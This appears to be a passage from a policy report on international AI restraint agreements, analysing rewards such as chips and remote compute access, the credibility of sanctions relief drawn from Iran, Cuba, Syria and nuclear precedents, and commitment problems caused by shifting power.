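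The GovAI report names five problems with sharing. It may be redundant if markets would spread the benefits anyway. It may be too great a burden on the governments and companies that would pay for it. It may also conflict with their strategic goals. The provider may later use the recipient's dependence to coerce it. Finally, sharing may increase the risks from AI, by giving dangerous systems to people who would misuse them or by intensifying competition. A state far behind the leader might not bother to race, but could change its mind if shared technology gave it a chance of winning. Sharing money instead makes losing the race less harmful.

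The table applies four tests to each reward. The ratings are judgements, and they would change with the recipient and the exact terms.

| Reward | Value to the recipient | Ease of withdrawal | Danger of misuse | Does the promising government control delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High if it cannot buy enough | Only future shipments | High, since they can train banned models | Partly: it issues licences, but companies make and sell the chips |
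| Remote use of chips | High, but less secure than owning them | Immediate | Moderate if the provider checks large jobs | Partly: cloud companies run the data centres |
| Supervised access to frontier models | High if it has nothing comparable | Immediate | Moderate to high, depending on the model | Little, unless it pays or compels the developer |
| Share of profits | High for poorer states, lower for China | Only future payments | Low, though money can buy chips | Little: it needs a legislature or willing companies |
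| Joint research | Moderate | Poor, since knowledge stays | Low for safety, high for training methods | Mostly, in public laboratories |
| Tariff cuts and market access | High for exporters | Easy | Low | Partly: some changes need legislation |

With supervised model access, the developer runs the system on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. It can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the account. If it handed over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could never take them back. Dennis and colleagues list China among the countries where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in January 2025, so access would be new there. People in most other countries could already use them, so a reward would have to be a lower price or a system not on general sale. Access to a model that is good at AI research would also speed up the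 recipient's AI development. Narrower systems, for defending computer networks or spotting epidemics, would largely avoid this problem.

Cash is the most flexible reward, but countries and companies have a poor record of sharing it. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement. Profit sharing might suit an agreement with poorer states, though it is hard to imagine Congress approving large payments to China.

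Joint research has a modest precedent in space, where the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions. Both countries benefit from avoiding collisions. Joint research on AI safety could also benefit both sides, as long as it avoided methods for training more capable models.

For China, tariff cuts and market access look like the best main reward. They add nothing directly to its computing capacity, and Chinese exporters who profit from them would have a reason to defend the agreement at home. But the United States also uses tariffs in ordinary trade disputes. If it raised them again over steel, China would lose its reward for restraint in AI without having broken any promise. The agreement should list the tariff cuts it includes and specify that they can't be reversed over unrelated disputes.

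### How chips undercut the limit they pay for

Proposals mention chips more often than any other reward. Chips also conflict most with the purpose of an agreement, because a state would receive more of the hardware it needs to develop AI in return for limiting its AI development.

Nvidia's H200 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a thousand H200s would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Diverting one chip in every 2,000 from an order of that size would supply the thousand needed. Under a looser ceiling of 10^26 operations, reaching the limit in the same 29 days would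 take 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. Chips are therefore most dangerous as a reward under the strictest agreements, which also need the largest rewards because they require the target to give up the most.

Delivered chips also weaken the threat. A cut-off would do less harm to a state that already has a large stock, so P, the harm from punishment, falls just as the coercer comes to depend on it.

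Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a state that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying, and the supplier keeps its leverage. This argument is persuasive while frontier AI keeps advancing, but it is weaker under an agreement that halts that advance, since rivals could not use newer chips for larger training runs either. A state that cheated would need only enough old chips to exceed a fixed limit on training runs, and better training methods would make those chips more useful each year.

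### What nuclear help bought

Governments have tried this kind of bargain before. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which led the United States to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. Article IV of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty later affirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to share equipment and knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who examined this exchange of technology for restraint as a model for AI. The nuclear record is mixed, although Dennis and colleagues describe similar grand bargains as successful.

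India is the best-known failure. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. The case shows that a country can keep a capability long after it stops honoring the promise it made to get it. It does not show that Article IV failed, because India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

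Studies comparing many countries disagree about whether civilian nuclear programmes make countries more likely to pursue weapons. In 2009 Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced security threats. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that a civilian programme makes weapons work easier, but also draws foreign attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements for many kinds of help, while Miller looked at energy programmes, which often rely on foreign suppliers for years.

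South Korea shows how that reliance can produce restraint. In 1975 the United States and Canada pressed it to give up buying a French plant that would have separated plutonium from used fuel. They made their support for its power reactors depend on this, and South Korea dropped the plant the following year. It also relied on American troops, so the reactor support does not fully explain its decision.

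The nuclear evidence favours rewards that the recipient continues to need and the supplier can stop. But nuclear suppliers can sell a power reactor while withholding the enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce bomb material. Chip suppliers lack this option because the same AI chips can run a hospital's software one month and train a banned model the next.

### Remote access and built-in limits

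A provider can recover the nuclear suppliers' advantage by keeping the chips and renting out their use. It can then cut off a customer at once. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could also classify computing jobs to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated international management of chips and computing power, with equitable and controllable access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a scheme in which a state could lose access to shared pools of computing power for a serious or repeated violation.

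Remote access is easy to withdraw, which reassures the provider but worries the recipient. A state that moves its hospitals or banks onto foreign computers is worse off after a cut-off than if it had never accepted the offer. It may also fear that the provider will read its data. In the compliance condition, remote access protects the coercer against misuse of the reward but lowers s, the target's estimate of its chance of receiving the reward. A data centre in a third country, run by an operator that both sides accept and paid for several years in advance, would divide the risk more evenly.

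American policy is moving in the opposite direction. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses chip exports, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The United States would have to make an exception to that rule to offer remote access.

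The other proposed answer is to build limits into the chips. A large training run splits its work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip that can connect to only a few others is much less useful for training but can still run smaller models. Other designs would report a chip's location, measure how much computing it does, or stop it working unless the supplier renews a digital licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms of this sort that "do not yet exist at governance grade."

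Even if these limits worked, the recipient would have to trust them. Chinese officials already suspect that they are buying something close to a chip that a foreign government can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks in its chips, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Engineers from both countries would probably have to inspect the design, and the limits would have to be simple enough to check. A limit on how many chips can connect is easier to accept than a remote switch because it works the same way whatever the supplier later decides.

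Until such chips exist, a cautious agreement would offer remote access first and ship chips later, in small batches, to sites that inspectors can visit.

### American chip licences as a record of promises

China has seen how Washington handles chip licences. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with export limits set under President Biden, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China. *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* reports that in July the administration assured Nvidia and AMD that it would allow such sales. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the August terms, under which the government would take 15 percent of the revenue, and observes that export controls had become leverage in trade talks.

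In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each licence application for such chips on its merits, instead of presuming that they would deny it. This time the government's share was 25 percent. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applied to the same chips if they came to China from a third country.

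The new policy did not guarantee a steady supply. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and no export could delay an American order. A Chinese company could therefore meet every condition and still go without chips because American demand had risen. BIS also made the change without advance notice or public comment, as US law allows, and a later government could reverse it just as quickly.

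By November 2026 American policy was inconsistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster. That same month BIS issued the rule against remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to BIS (2026). A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which of these offices would have to agree before a promised licence was issued.

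This record weakens the case for offering a chip licence as a reward, although it involved no broken treaty. The assurances of 2025 went to American companies, and two of the biggest changes favoured China. Nvidia built the H20 to the government's own specification and then lost its Chinese sales of the chip, much as a target fears that compliance will bring a new demand. China then gained access to a better chip, the H200, without limiting its AI development. In BIS's announcement, Kessler justified the sales by saying that they would strengthen American technology. If access changes for reasons unrelated to China's conduct, Beijing has little reason to believe that restraint would secure it.

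The January rule also changed what China expects. Once H200s are on sale, offering them in return for restraint adds no incentive, and refusing to sell them becomes a punishment. Even then, it was uncertain how much China valued the chips. Chinese companies had placed very large orders, but *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported a comment by David Sacks, a White House adviser, that China was rejecting the chip. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement may place little value on chips that its companies want to buy.

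If an agreement does include chips, it should promise a set number over a set period, and specify which violations would stop deliveries and who decides whether one has occurred. The United States would also have to exempt those chips from the rule that puts American customers first. Even then, a valid licence may bring little business if banks and suppliers are afraid to take part.

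## Making promised sanctions relief arrive

Sanctions relief is the lifting or suspension of economic penalties in return for compliance. A government may promise relief it has no power to deliver, often because a legislature has written the penalties into law. Even if it lifts the penalties, banks and companies may still refuse to deal with the target. In both cases, the target has given something up and gets little in return. Most of the evidence concerns oil and banking, but relief from controls on AI chips could fail in the same two ways.

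### Who can lift which sanctions

American sanctions on Iran have built up since 1979. Presidents imposed many of them by executive order, mostly under a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A president can revoke such an order in a day, and a successor can restore it just as quickly. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies the orders and can issue licences for dealings they forbid.

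Congress imposed other sanctions by statute. These laws usually let the president waive a penalty for a few months at a time, but only Congress can repeal them. In December 2016, while Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act for ten more years, by votes of 99 to 0 in the Senate and 419 to 1 in the House.

Orders and statutes can both contain secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with the target. The usual threat is to shut them out of the American financial system. An international bank can hardly operate without dollars, so it will normally give up its Iranian customers rather than risk exclusion.

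| Layer | Who can lift it | Why the target may doubt the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A successor can restore it at once |
| Licence or waiver | Officials under the president | It expires, and officials can withdraw it early |
| Statute | Congress | The president cannot deliver the votes |
| UN sanctions | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members, with no veto | Any permanent member can block the change |
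| Allies' own sanctions | Each ally, or all EU members together | The coercer does not control them |

A single act of relief may have to address several sets of sanctions. In June 2026 OFAC licensed sales of Iranian oil for 60 days. The notice that later withdrew the licence, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), lists four executive orders from 2018 to 2020 as well as counter-terrorism regulations. The licence left European and British sanctions in force, according to Seward & Kissel's *OFAC authorizes sale of Iranian oil for 60 days*.

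### Laws that outlast their purpose

In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy fee on educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, many of whom were Jewish. Congress responded with the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, which denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government rejected a trade agreement on those terms. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

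By the early 1990s Russians could leave freely, and in 1994 President Clinton found that Russia fully complied with the amendment. It still applied to Russia for another 18 years. The US charged normal tariffs on Russian goods throughout, so the direct cost was small, but the US government had to keep certifying Russia's compliance and could not make its trade status permanent. Repeal would have taken time and votes in Congress and brought little domestic benefit. Some members also wanted to keep the amendment as leverage in other disputes, including one over American poultry exports.

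Congress finally lifted the amendment for Russia in December 2012 to help American exporters. Russia had joined the World Trade Organization that August, and they could not claim the full benefits of its membership while the amendment stood. The act that gave Russia the relief it had earned by letting people leave also imposed new sanctions on Russian officials linked to human rights abuses, and Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children.

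The Helms–Burton Act of 1996 made sanctions relief for Cuba even harder to grant. Until then, presidents had wide discretion to loosen the American embargo. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group, killing four people. Within three weeks, President Clinton signed the act, which wrote the existing embargo into statute. He could then suspend it only once Cuba had a transitional government that excluded both Fidel and Raúl Castro and was preparing for free elections, so the Castros could not obtain relief without giving up power.

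President Obama restored diplomatic relations with Cuba in 2015 and used his licensing powers to allow more travel and trade, but he could not end the embargo. President Trump began reversing those changes in 2017. Helms–Burton also let Americans sue companies that used property Cuba had confiscated. Successive presidents suspended that right for more than 20 years, until Trump let the lawsuits proceed in 2019. Investors who had relied on the suspensions could then be sued under the existing law.

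Jackson–Vanik did its target much less harm because presidents could waive it indefinitely and did. But its history also shows that a narrow demand does not prevent lock-in. Congress asked for free emigration, got it, and left the law in place. A better statute would state when it ends. For example, it could expire once inspectors certify compliance unless Congress votes to extend it, so that the restrictions would lift if Congress did nothing.

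### Fast relief for Syria

Syria shows how quickly layered sanctions can be lifted when few people want to keep them. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 13 May 2025 Trump announced that he would lift American sanctions, and ten days later the Treasury issued a broad licence. The State Department also issued a 180-day waiver of the Caesar Act, a 2019 statute that exposed foreigners to sanctions for doing business with the Syrian government. The EU lifted its main economic sanctions the same month. Trump revoked the underlying executive orders at the end of June, and Congress repealed the Caesar Act in December 2025.

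Congress repealed the law seven months after relief was promised. That is very fast, but the law targeted a government that no longer existed, and Saudi Arabia and Turkey, both important to Washington, had also pressed for relief. Congress would probably take longer to vote on relief for a rival government that complied and stayed in power.

Money took time to reach Syria after it became legal to send. Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid off Syria's debt of about $15 million to the World Bank, which made the country eligible for new grants. In August 2025, gas from Azerbaijan, funded by Qatar, began arriving through Turkey and improved the electricity supply. Gulf companies announced projects worth billions of dollars, though many were preliminary agreements. Foreign banks were slow to reopen accounts for Syrian banks, and Washington kept Syria on its list of state sponsors of terrorism throughout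 2025.

In mid-2025 the World Bank forecast that Syria's economy would grow by only 1 percent that year. It later estimated that reconstruction would cost about $216 billion. Sanctions explain only part of the economy's weakness, since 13 years of war had destroyed power stations, housing and much of the state. Lifting sanctions could let investors in, but they would still need a safe country and a working bank to pay through.

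### Why European banks stayed out of Iran

Iran is the better test of overcompliance, in which firms and banks refuse lawful business for fear of penalties. On 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required nuclear steps, the UN and EU lifted their main nuclear sanctions. Iranian banks rejoined SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The United States stopped penalising foreigners for buying Iranian oil or investing in Iran's energy industry, and it removed about 400 names from its sanctions lists.

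Most American trade with Iran remained illegal. Foreign banks still could not pass Iranian payments through the United States, which ruled out most business in dollars. Sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights also stayed in place. In particular, foreigners risked penalties for significant dealings with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with wide and sometimes hidden business interests. A European bank could therefore finance an apparently ordinary factory and later learn that the IRGC owned part of it.

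Banks had recently seen how large the penalties for violating sanctions could be. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for moving money on behalf of Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Commerzbank, a German bank, paid $1.45 billion the next year in a case that included Iranian payments. Few banks expected to earn enough in Iran to justify that risk.

In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that legitimate business with Iran was permitted. That week Stuart Levey, the chief legal officer of HSBC, wrote that the bank had no intention of taking on new business in Iran. Levey had previously run the Treasury's campaign to cut Iranian banks off from the global financial system. He pointed out that, despite Kerry's encouragement, banks still did not know how American regulators and prosecutors would later judge such business.

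Despite the banks' reluctance, a good deal of relief did arrive.

| Measure | Before relief | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | Just over 1 million barrels a day | About 2.5 million |
| Trade with the EU | €7.7 billion in 2015 | €21 billion |
| Foreign direct investment | About $2 billion in 2015 | About $5 billion |

Iran's oil exports recovered quickly because buyers already had refineries that could use the oil and could stop buying at any time. Investment, which takes years to pay off and usually needs large banks, more than doubled but fell far short of the $30 billion to $50 billion a year that President Hassan Rouhani had said Iran needed. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft it had contracted to supply when the United States left the nuclear deal. The oil figure for 2017 comes from The National's *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five year low* (2026).

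Overcompliance explains only part of the shortfall. Some of the business that banks turned down was still illegal. Iran's own banks were weak and had poor controls against money laundering. Investors could also see that the leading Republican candidates opposed the deal. A bank worried about hidden IRGC ownership might change its mind if the Treasury gave it clear rules, but a bank that expected the next president to restore the sanctions would need some protection against that.

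### Withdrawal and snapback

The fear of reversal proved justified. When Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, he gave companies between 90 and 180 days to leave before secondary sanctions returned. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project. The EU barred its companies from obeying the American sanctions, but most large ones left Iran anyway to keep their access to the American market.

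France, Germany and Britain, which still supported the deal, then set up a company called INSTEX to let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money across borders. A European company that bought from Iran would pay a European company that sold to Iran, and Iranian firms would settle up in the same way. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in 2020, and closed in 2023. Its owners could offer companies a legal way to pay, but could not protect them from losing their American business if they used it.

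Iran's relief from UN sanctions lasted longer, but it was subject to snapback, a rule that automatically restores lifted penalties after a complaint of violation. Any state still taking part in the 2015 deal could complain of a serious breach. The Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A single veto of that resolution was therefore enough to restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

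The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025, citing Iran's nuclear violations. Most of those violations had followed the American withdrawal. UN sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

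Snapback probably helped Western governments agree to lift UN sanctions, because they could restore them without winning a new vote if Iran cheated. But investors also knew they could lose permission to trade in a month. The UN resolution offered some protection by exempting contracts signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the work itself had been allowed. A future agreement could keep that exemption and require a neutral body to confirm a violation before sanctions return. The confirmation step would slow snapback but lower the risk that a complying target loses its relief.

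### Sixteen days of oil relief in 2026

Sanctions relief was again central to American talks with Iran in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran that February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the fighting and negotiate a nuclear deal within 60 days (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

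The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), reproduced by Iran Watch, set out sanctions relief in stages. The United States would immediately license oil exports and the banking, insurance and shipping they required. It would also make Iran's frozen funds "fully available for use", but the two sides had yet to agree on the procedures. All other sanctions, including UN sanctions, would end on a schedule set by a final deal. Iran would start talks on that deal only once the early measures had begun.

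Five days before the signing, a senior American official insisted that Iran would get no relief until inspectors verified its compliance, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026). The memorandum gave Iran more than that but left the hardest questions open. The two sides had already disagreed over the frozen money. In a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US and Iran wrangle over frozen funds* (2026), an Iranian source said that Iran wanted $6 billion to $12 billion handed over, while Washington would release money only in stages and for humanitarian goods. On 23 June Iran announced an agreement to release $12 billion, but Washington had not confirmed it, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026).

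OFAC issued the oil licence on 21 June. It formally applied to Americans. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the relief, expected Chinese refiners, shippers and banks to treat it as protecting them too, because the Treasury rarely penalises foreigners for what it lets Americans do. Chinese refineries already bought about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports.

An analyst quoted by The National said no new buyers came forward. Refiners usually arrange cargoes 45 to 60 days ahead, so a 60-day licence would have nearly run out before a new buyer's oil arrived. Weekly shipments roughly doubled to about nine million barrels, but before the licence was issued and just as the United States was agreeing to lift a naval blockade. Just Security's *Expert Q&A Decoding the Treasury Department's Actions on Iran* adds that the licence was hard to use because it made no exception for dealings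 involving the IRGC and the State Department published no waivers of its own.

On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and OFAC revoked the licence within hours. An American official blamed Iran's conduct in the strait, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). Iran had promised ships safe passage, so Washington could argue that it was responding to a violation. But it acted alone, less than three weeks after the two sides had agreed to set up a body to monitor the memorandum. Companies had ten days to wind down their transactions. During that time, an Iranian seller still under sanctions could load a cargo lawfully and not get its money, because companies had to pay it into a blocked account in the United States, as Reed Smith's *OFAC revokes Iran General License X* explains.

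By late September even the offer was in dispute. Egypt Independent's *Trump open to Iran sanctions relief for ‘concrete progress’ on nuclear issues* (2026) carried a CNN report that Trump would grant relief and release funds as part of a final deal. The next day i24NEWS's *Trump denies offering Iran sanctions relief as Tehran awaits formal US response* (2026) reported his denial.

In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described a plan under which the United States would lift its recent sanctions and meet other commitments on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait on the second. He said in an interview reported in Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026) that Washington had not responded positively. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Iran, US yet to reach point of implementing two-day plan* (2026) that by 29 November the two governments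 had not reached the point of carrying it out. A one-day gap limits how long Iran must wait for its reward, but Washington would still have to move first. The plan also does nothing to keep the relief in place after the second day.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

The target has to discount promised relief for each thing that could go wrong. Suppose full relief would be worth 50 to it. It sees a 0.8 chance that the coercer legally lifts the sanctions, a 0.5 chance that companies then return, and a 0.6 chance that the next government keeps the relief in place. The chance that the reward arrives and lasts is

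s = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

so the target counts the relief as 0.24 × 50 = 12.

Relief worth 12 may still be enough. In the earlier example of the harsher posture, a reward had to make up a shortfall of only 5, so the target would comply. If the target lost 10 more by complying, the shortfall would be 15 and it would refuse. The coercer could then promise relief worth more than 62.5, or it could raise the chance of companies returning from 0.5 to 0.65, which would bring the value of the original offer to 15.6. Raising that chance may well be less of a burden on the coercer.

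Even perfecting one link does little if the others stay weak. If the legislature repealed every sanction in advance, raising 0.8 to 1, the relief would still be worth only 15 to the target. Durability is the most promising link to strengthen because companies care about it too. If better protection against reversal by the next government raised the chance that relief lasts from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chance that companies return rose from 0.5 to 0.7 as a result, the relief would be worth about 25.

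The target keeps what it earned before a later government cancels the relief, so the example is too harsh in treating that relief as worthless. If the 50 arrives evenly over five years and the government might change after two, the target can expect 20 from the first two years and 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the other three. Multiplying the total of 38 by the other two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, gives 15.2 instead of 12. Providing more of the relief early would raise that figure, but it would leave the coercer with less to withhold if the target cheated later.

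### Ways to make relief more dependable

Before the target gives anything up, the coercer's legislature could pass a law that suspends named sanctions as soon as inspectors certify a named step. If the vote fails, the target learns that the promise was empty while it still has something to bargain with. The 2015 Iran deal had no such law. The procedure that President Obama had negotiated with Congress let the relief start but left the sanctions statutes in place. It is unclear whether the 2015 law behind that procedure applied to the 2026 memorandum. Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief* notes that, if it did, a review by Congress could have restricted some relief. An early vote would settle such questions, though legislators may add demands, and no Congress can stop a later one from imposing new sanctions.

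Banks need written clearance more than encouragement. A useful clearance would list the permitted transactions, specify the customer checks a bank must make, and protect a bank that made those checks even if the IRGC later turned out to own the customer's business. It should also let companies finish and collect payment for work begun while the licence was valid. The Atlantic Council warned in 2026 that major American banks might stay away from Iran without clear guidelines, leaving buyers to use slower and more expensive ways to pay. Federal and state authorities would have to sign the clearance together, because a Treasury letter does not bind state regulators. In 2012, New York State's banking regulator fined the British bank Standard Chartered $340 million over Iranian payments, acting ahead of the federal agencies.

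Prepaid funds avoid much of this difficulty, because the target receives money whether or not companies return. The funds must be held where the coercer cannot freeze them again, unlike the $6 billion in Qatar. Delivery can also be awkward. In January 2016 the United States agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a dispute over an arms purchase from before 1979, and it sent the money in cash because sanctions had cut Iran off from ordinary banking. Iran freed several American prisoners the same weekend, and critics called the payment a ransom. A government that prepays should expect the same accusation, and it will not get the money back if the target later cheats.

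Small matched steps reduce what either side can lose. Under an interim agreement in 2013, Iran paused parts of its nuclear programme and received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments over about six months, two of which depended on its progress in diluting enriched uranium. The arrangement held, and the negotiators extended it until they reached the 2015 deal. It worked partly because both sides' steps were easy to divide and Iran could benefit from the cash without investors returning. Instalments of trade permission are less useful, because companies won't build factories under a two-month licence. Matching works best when the steps are equally hard to undo. A target that only pauses its work can reasonably accept a temporary licence, but one that destroys equipment should receive money it can keep or a change in the law.

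An agreement could compensate the target if the coercer withdraws without proof of a violation. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had no such provision. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty, and in October 2018 the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in humanitarian goods and parts for civil aircraft. The United States announced that day that it would end the treaty. A third party should therefore hold the compensation money before the target complies. Part of it could insure companies against losses if sanctions return, which would also make them more willing to invest. As with any escrow, a neutral party would have to judge who broke the agreement.

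A schedule for an AI agreement could combine several of these measures. The periods here are only illustrative.

| Stage | What the target does | What the coercer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before compliance | Nothing irreversible | Passes a conditional suspension law, publishes clearances and places compensation with a third party |
| First three months | Pauses a large training run | Releases a cash instalment and issues licences lasting at least two years |
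| Once inspectors confirm the pause | Moves its chips to monitored sites | Suspends the named sanctions and pays a second instalment |
| After two years of confirmed compliance | Keeps to the limit | Lets the underlying statute expire |

### Chip controls as the next locked-in sanctions

American limits on chip exports to China still rest largely on Commerce Department regulations, which a president can change quickly. That makes relief easy to grant and, as the record of chip licensing shows, easy to reverse. Members of Congress have tried to limit this discretion. Senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, which would require the department to refuse, for 30 months, licences to sell China more powerful chips than it could buy at the time. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips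 to China much as it can block arms sales. Bills not passed before a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, but members can reintroduce them.

The defence act that repealed the Caesar Act sanctions on Syria in December 2025 also wrote into law limits on American investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips. If an AI agreement promised China relief from both these limits and the chip controls, the president might be able to deliver only part of it without Congress.

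Putting chip controls into statute would strengthen the threat of controls but weaken the assurance that they would be lifted in return for compliance. The SAFE Chips Act would weaken that assurance less than Jackson–Vanik did because it would expire automatically. A permanent law would need a clause letting the president suspend the controls once inspectors certified compliance with an AI agreement. It should leave out conditions about Taiwan or human rights, which would make relief depend on demands unrelated to AI.

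Overcompliance might be milder with China than it was with Iran, because Nvidia wants to sell there and the Chinese market is worth far more to most companies than Iran's ever was. But suppliers of equipment and services may be more cautious. When Washington restricted American support for advanced Chinese chipmaking in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant. Companies also risk large penalties if they make mistakes. Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million penalty for selling to the Chinese company Huawei.

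Chinese buyers may hold back too. A company that has rewritten its software for Chinese chips will hesitate to return to American ones if Washington could cut off the supply again. Advanced chips take months to make, so a short licence would help a data centre builder as little as the 60-day oil licence helped a refiner in India.

The agreement should measure relief by what suppliers deliver or offer at a normal price, since a licence may not lead to any deliveries. If deliveries fall short because an American office withholds approval or a bank refuses the payment, China could draw the value of the shortfall from a fund set aside in advance. The United States would owe nothing if Chinese companies declined a genuine offer.

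## Promising not to exploit a state that holds back on AI

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could respond by enriching uranium beyond the agreed limits. A state that holds back on AI may have no such remedy. A rival that gains a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime could break its promises without fearing a response.

A state can hold back by limiting its own AI development, as an agreement would require, or by not attacking a rival's data centres. Either way, it gives up a chance to act while it is still strong enough, and then depends on how a more powerful state treats it.

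### Why shifting power undermines promises

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, some peaceful division would leave both better off. One reason they may not agree on it is a commitment problem, in which a state would later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody could stop it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but the gunslingers cannot rely on this, because shooting one of them would end their dealings.

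Growing power creates a similar problem. Suppose a rising state and a declining state share something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value and give the rest to the winner. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning, so the declining state could expect 40 a year. If it waits and the rising state's chance of winning reaches 70 percent, the rising state could expect 56 from a war. The declining state would have to concede that much to keep the peace and could keep at most 44, which is better than 40, so it waits. If the rising state's chance would reach 90 percent, the declining state could keep at most 28, so it does better by attacking at once.

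Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, they save 20, so they stay at peace when the rising state's expected gain from war grows by 16 and fight when it grows by 32.

The rising state would be willing to make concessions to avoid the attack. But even if it handed over the whole 100 this year, the declining state would be 60 better off now and 12 worse off in every later year. If the shift took decades, the rising state could spread its concessions over many years and might make up for the declining state's loss, but a sudden shift doesn't leave enough time to do this.

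This can happen even when both states know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Fearon argues that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. On this reading, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil, though nobody expected Iraqi troops in America. A government might sabotage a rival's AI project for a similar reason.

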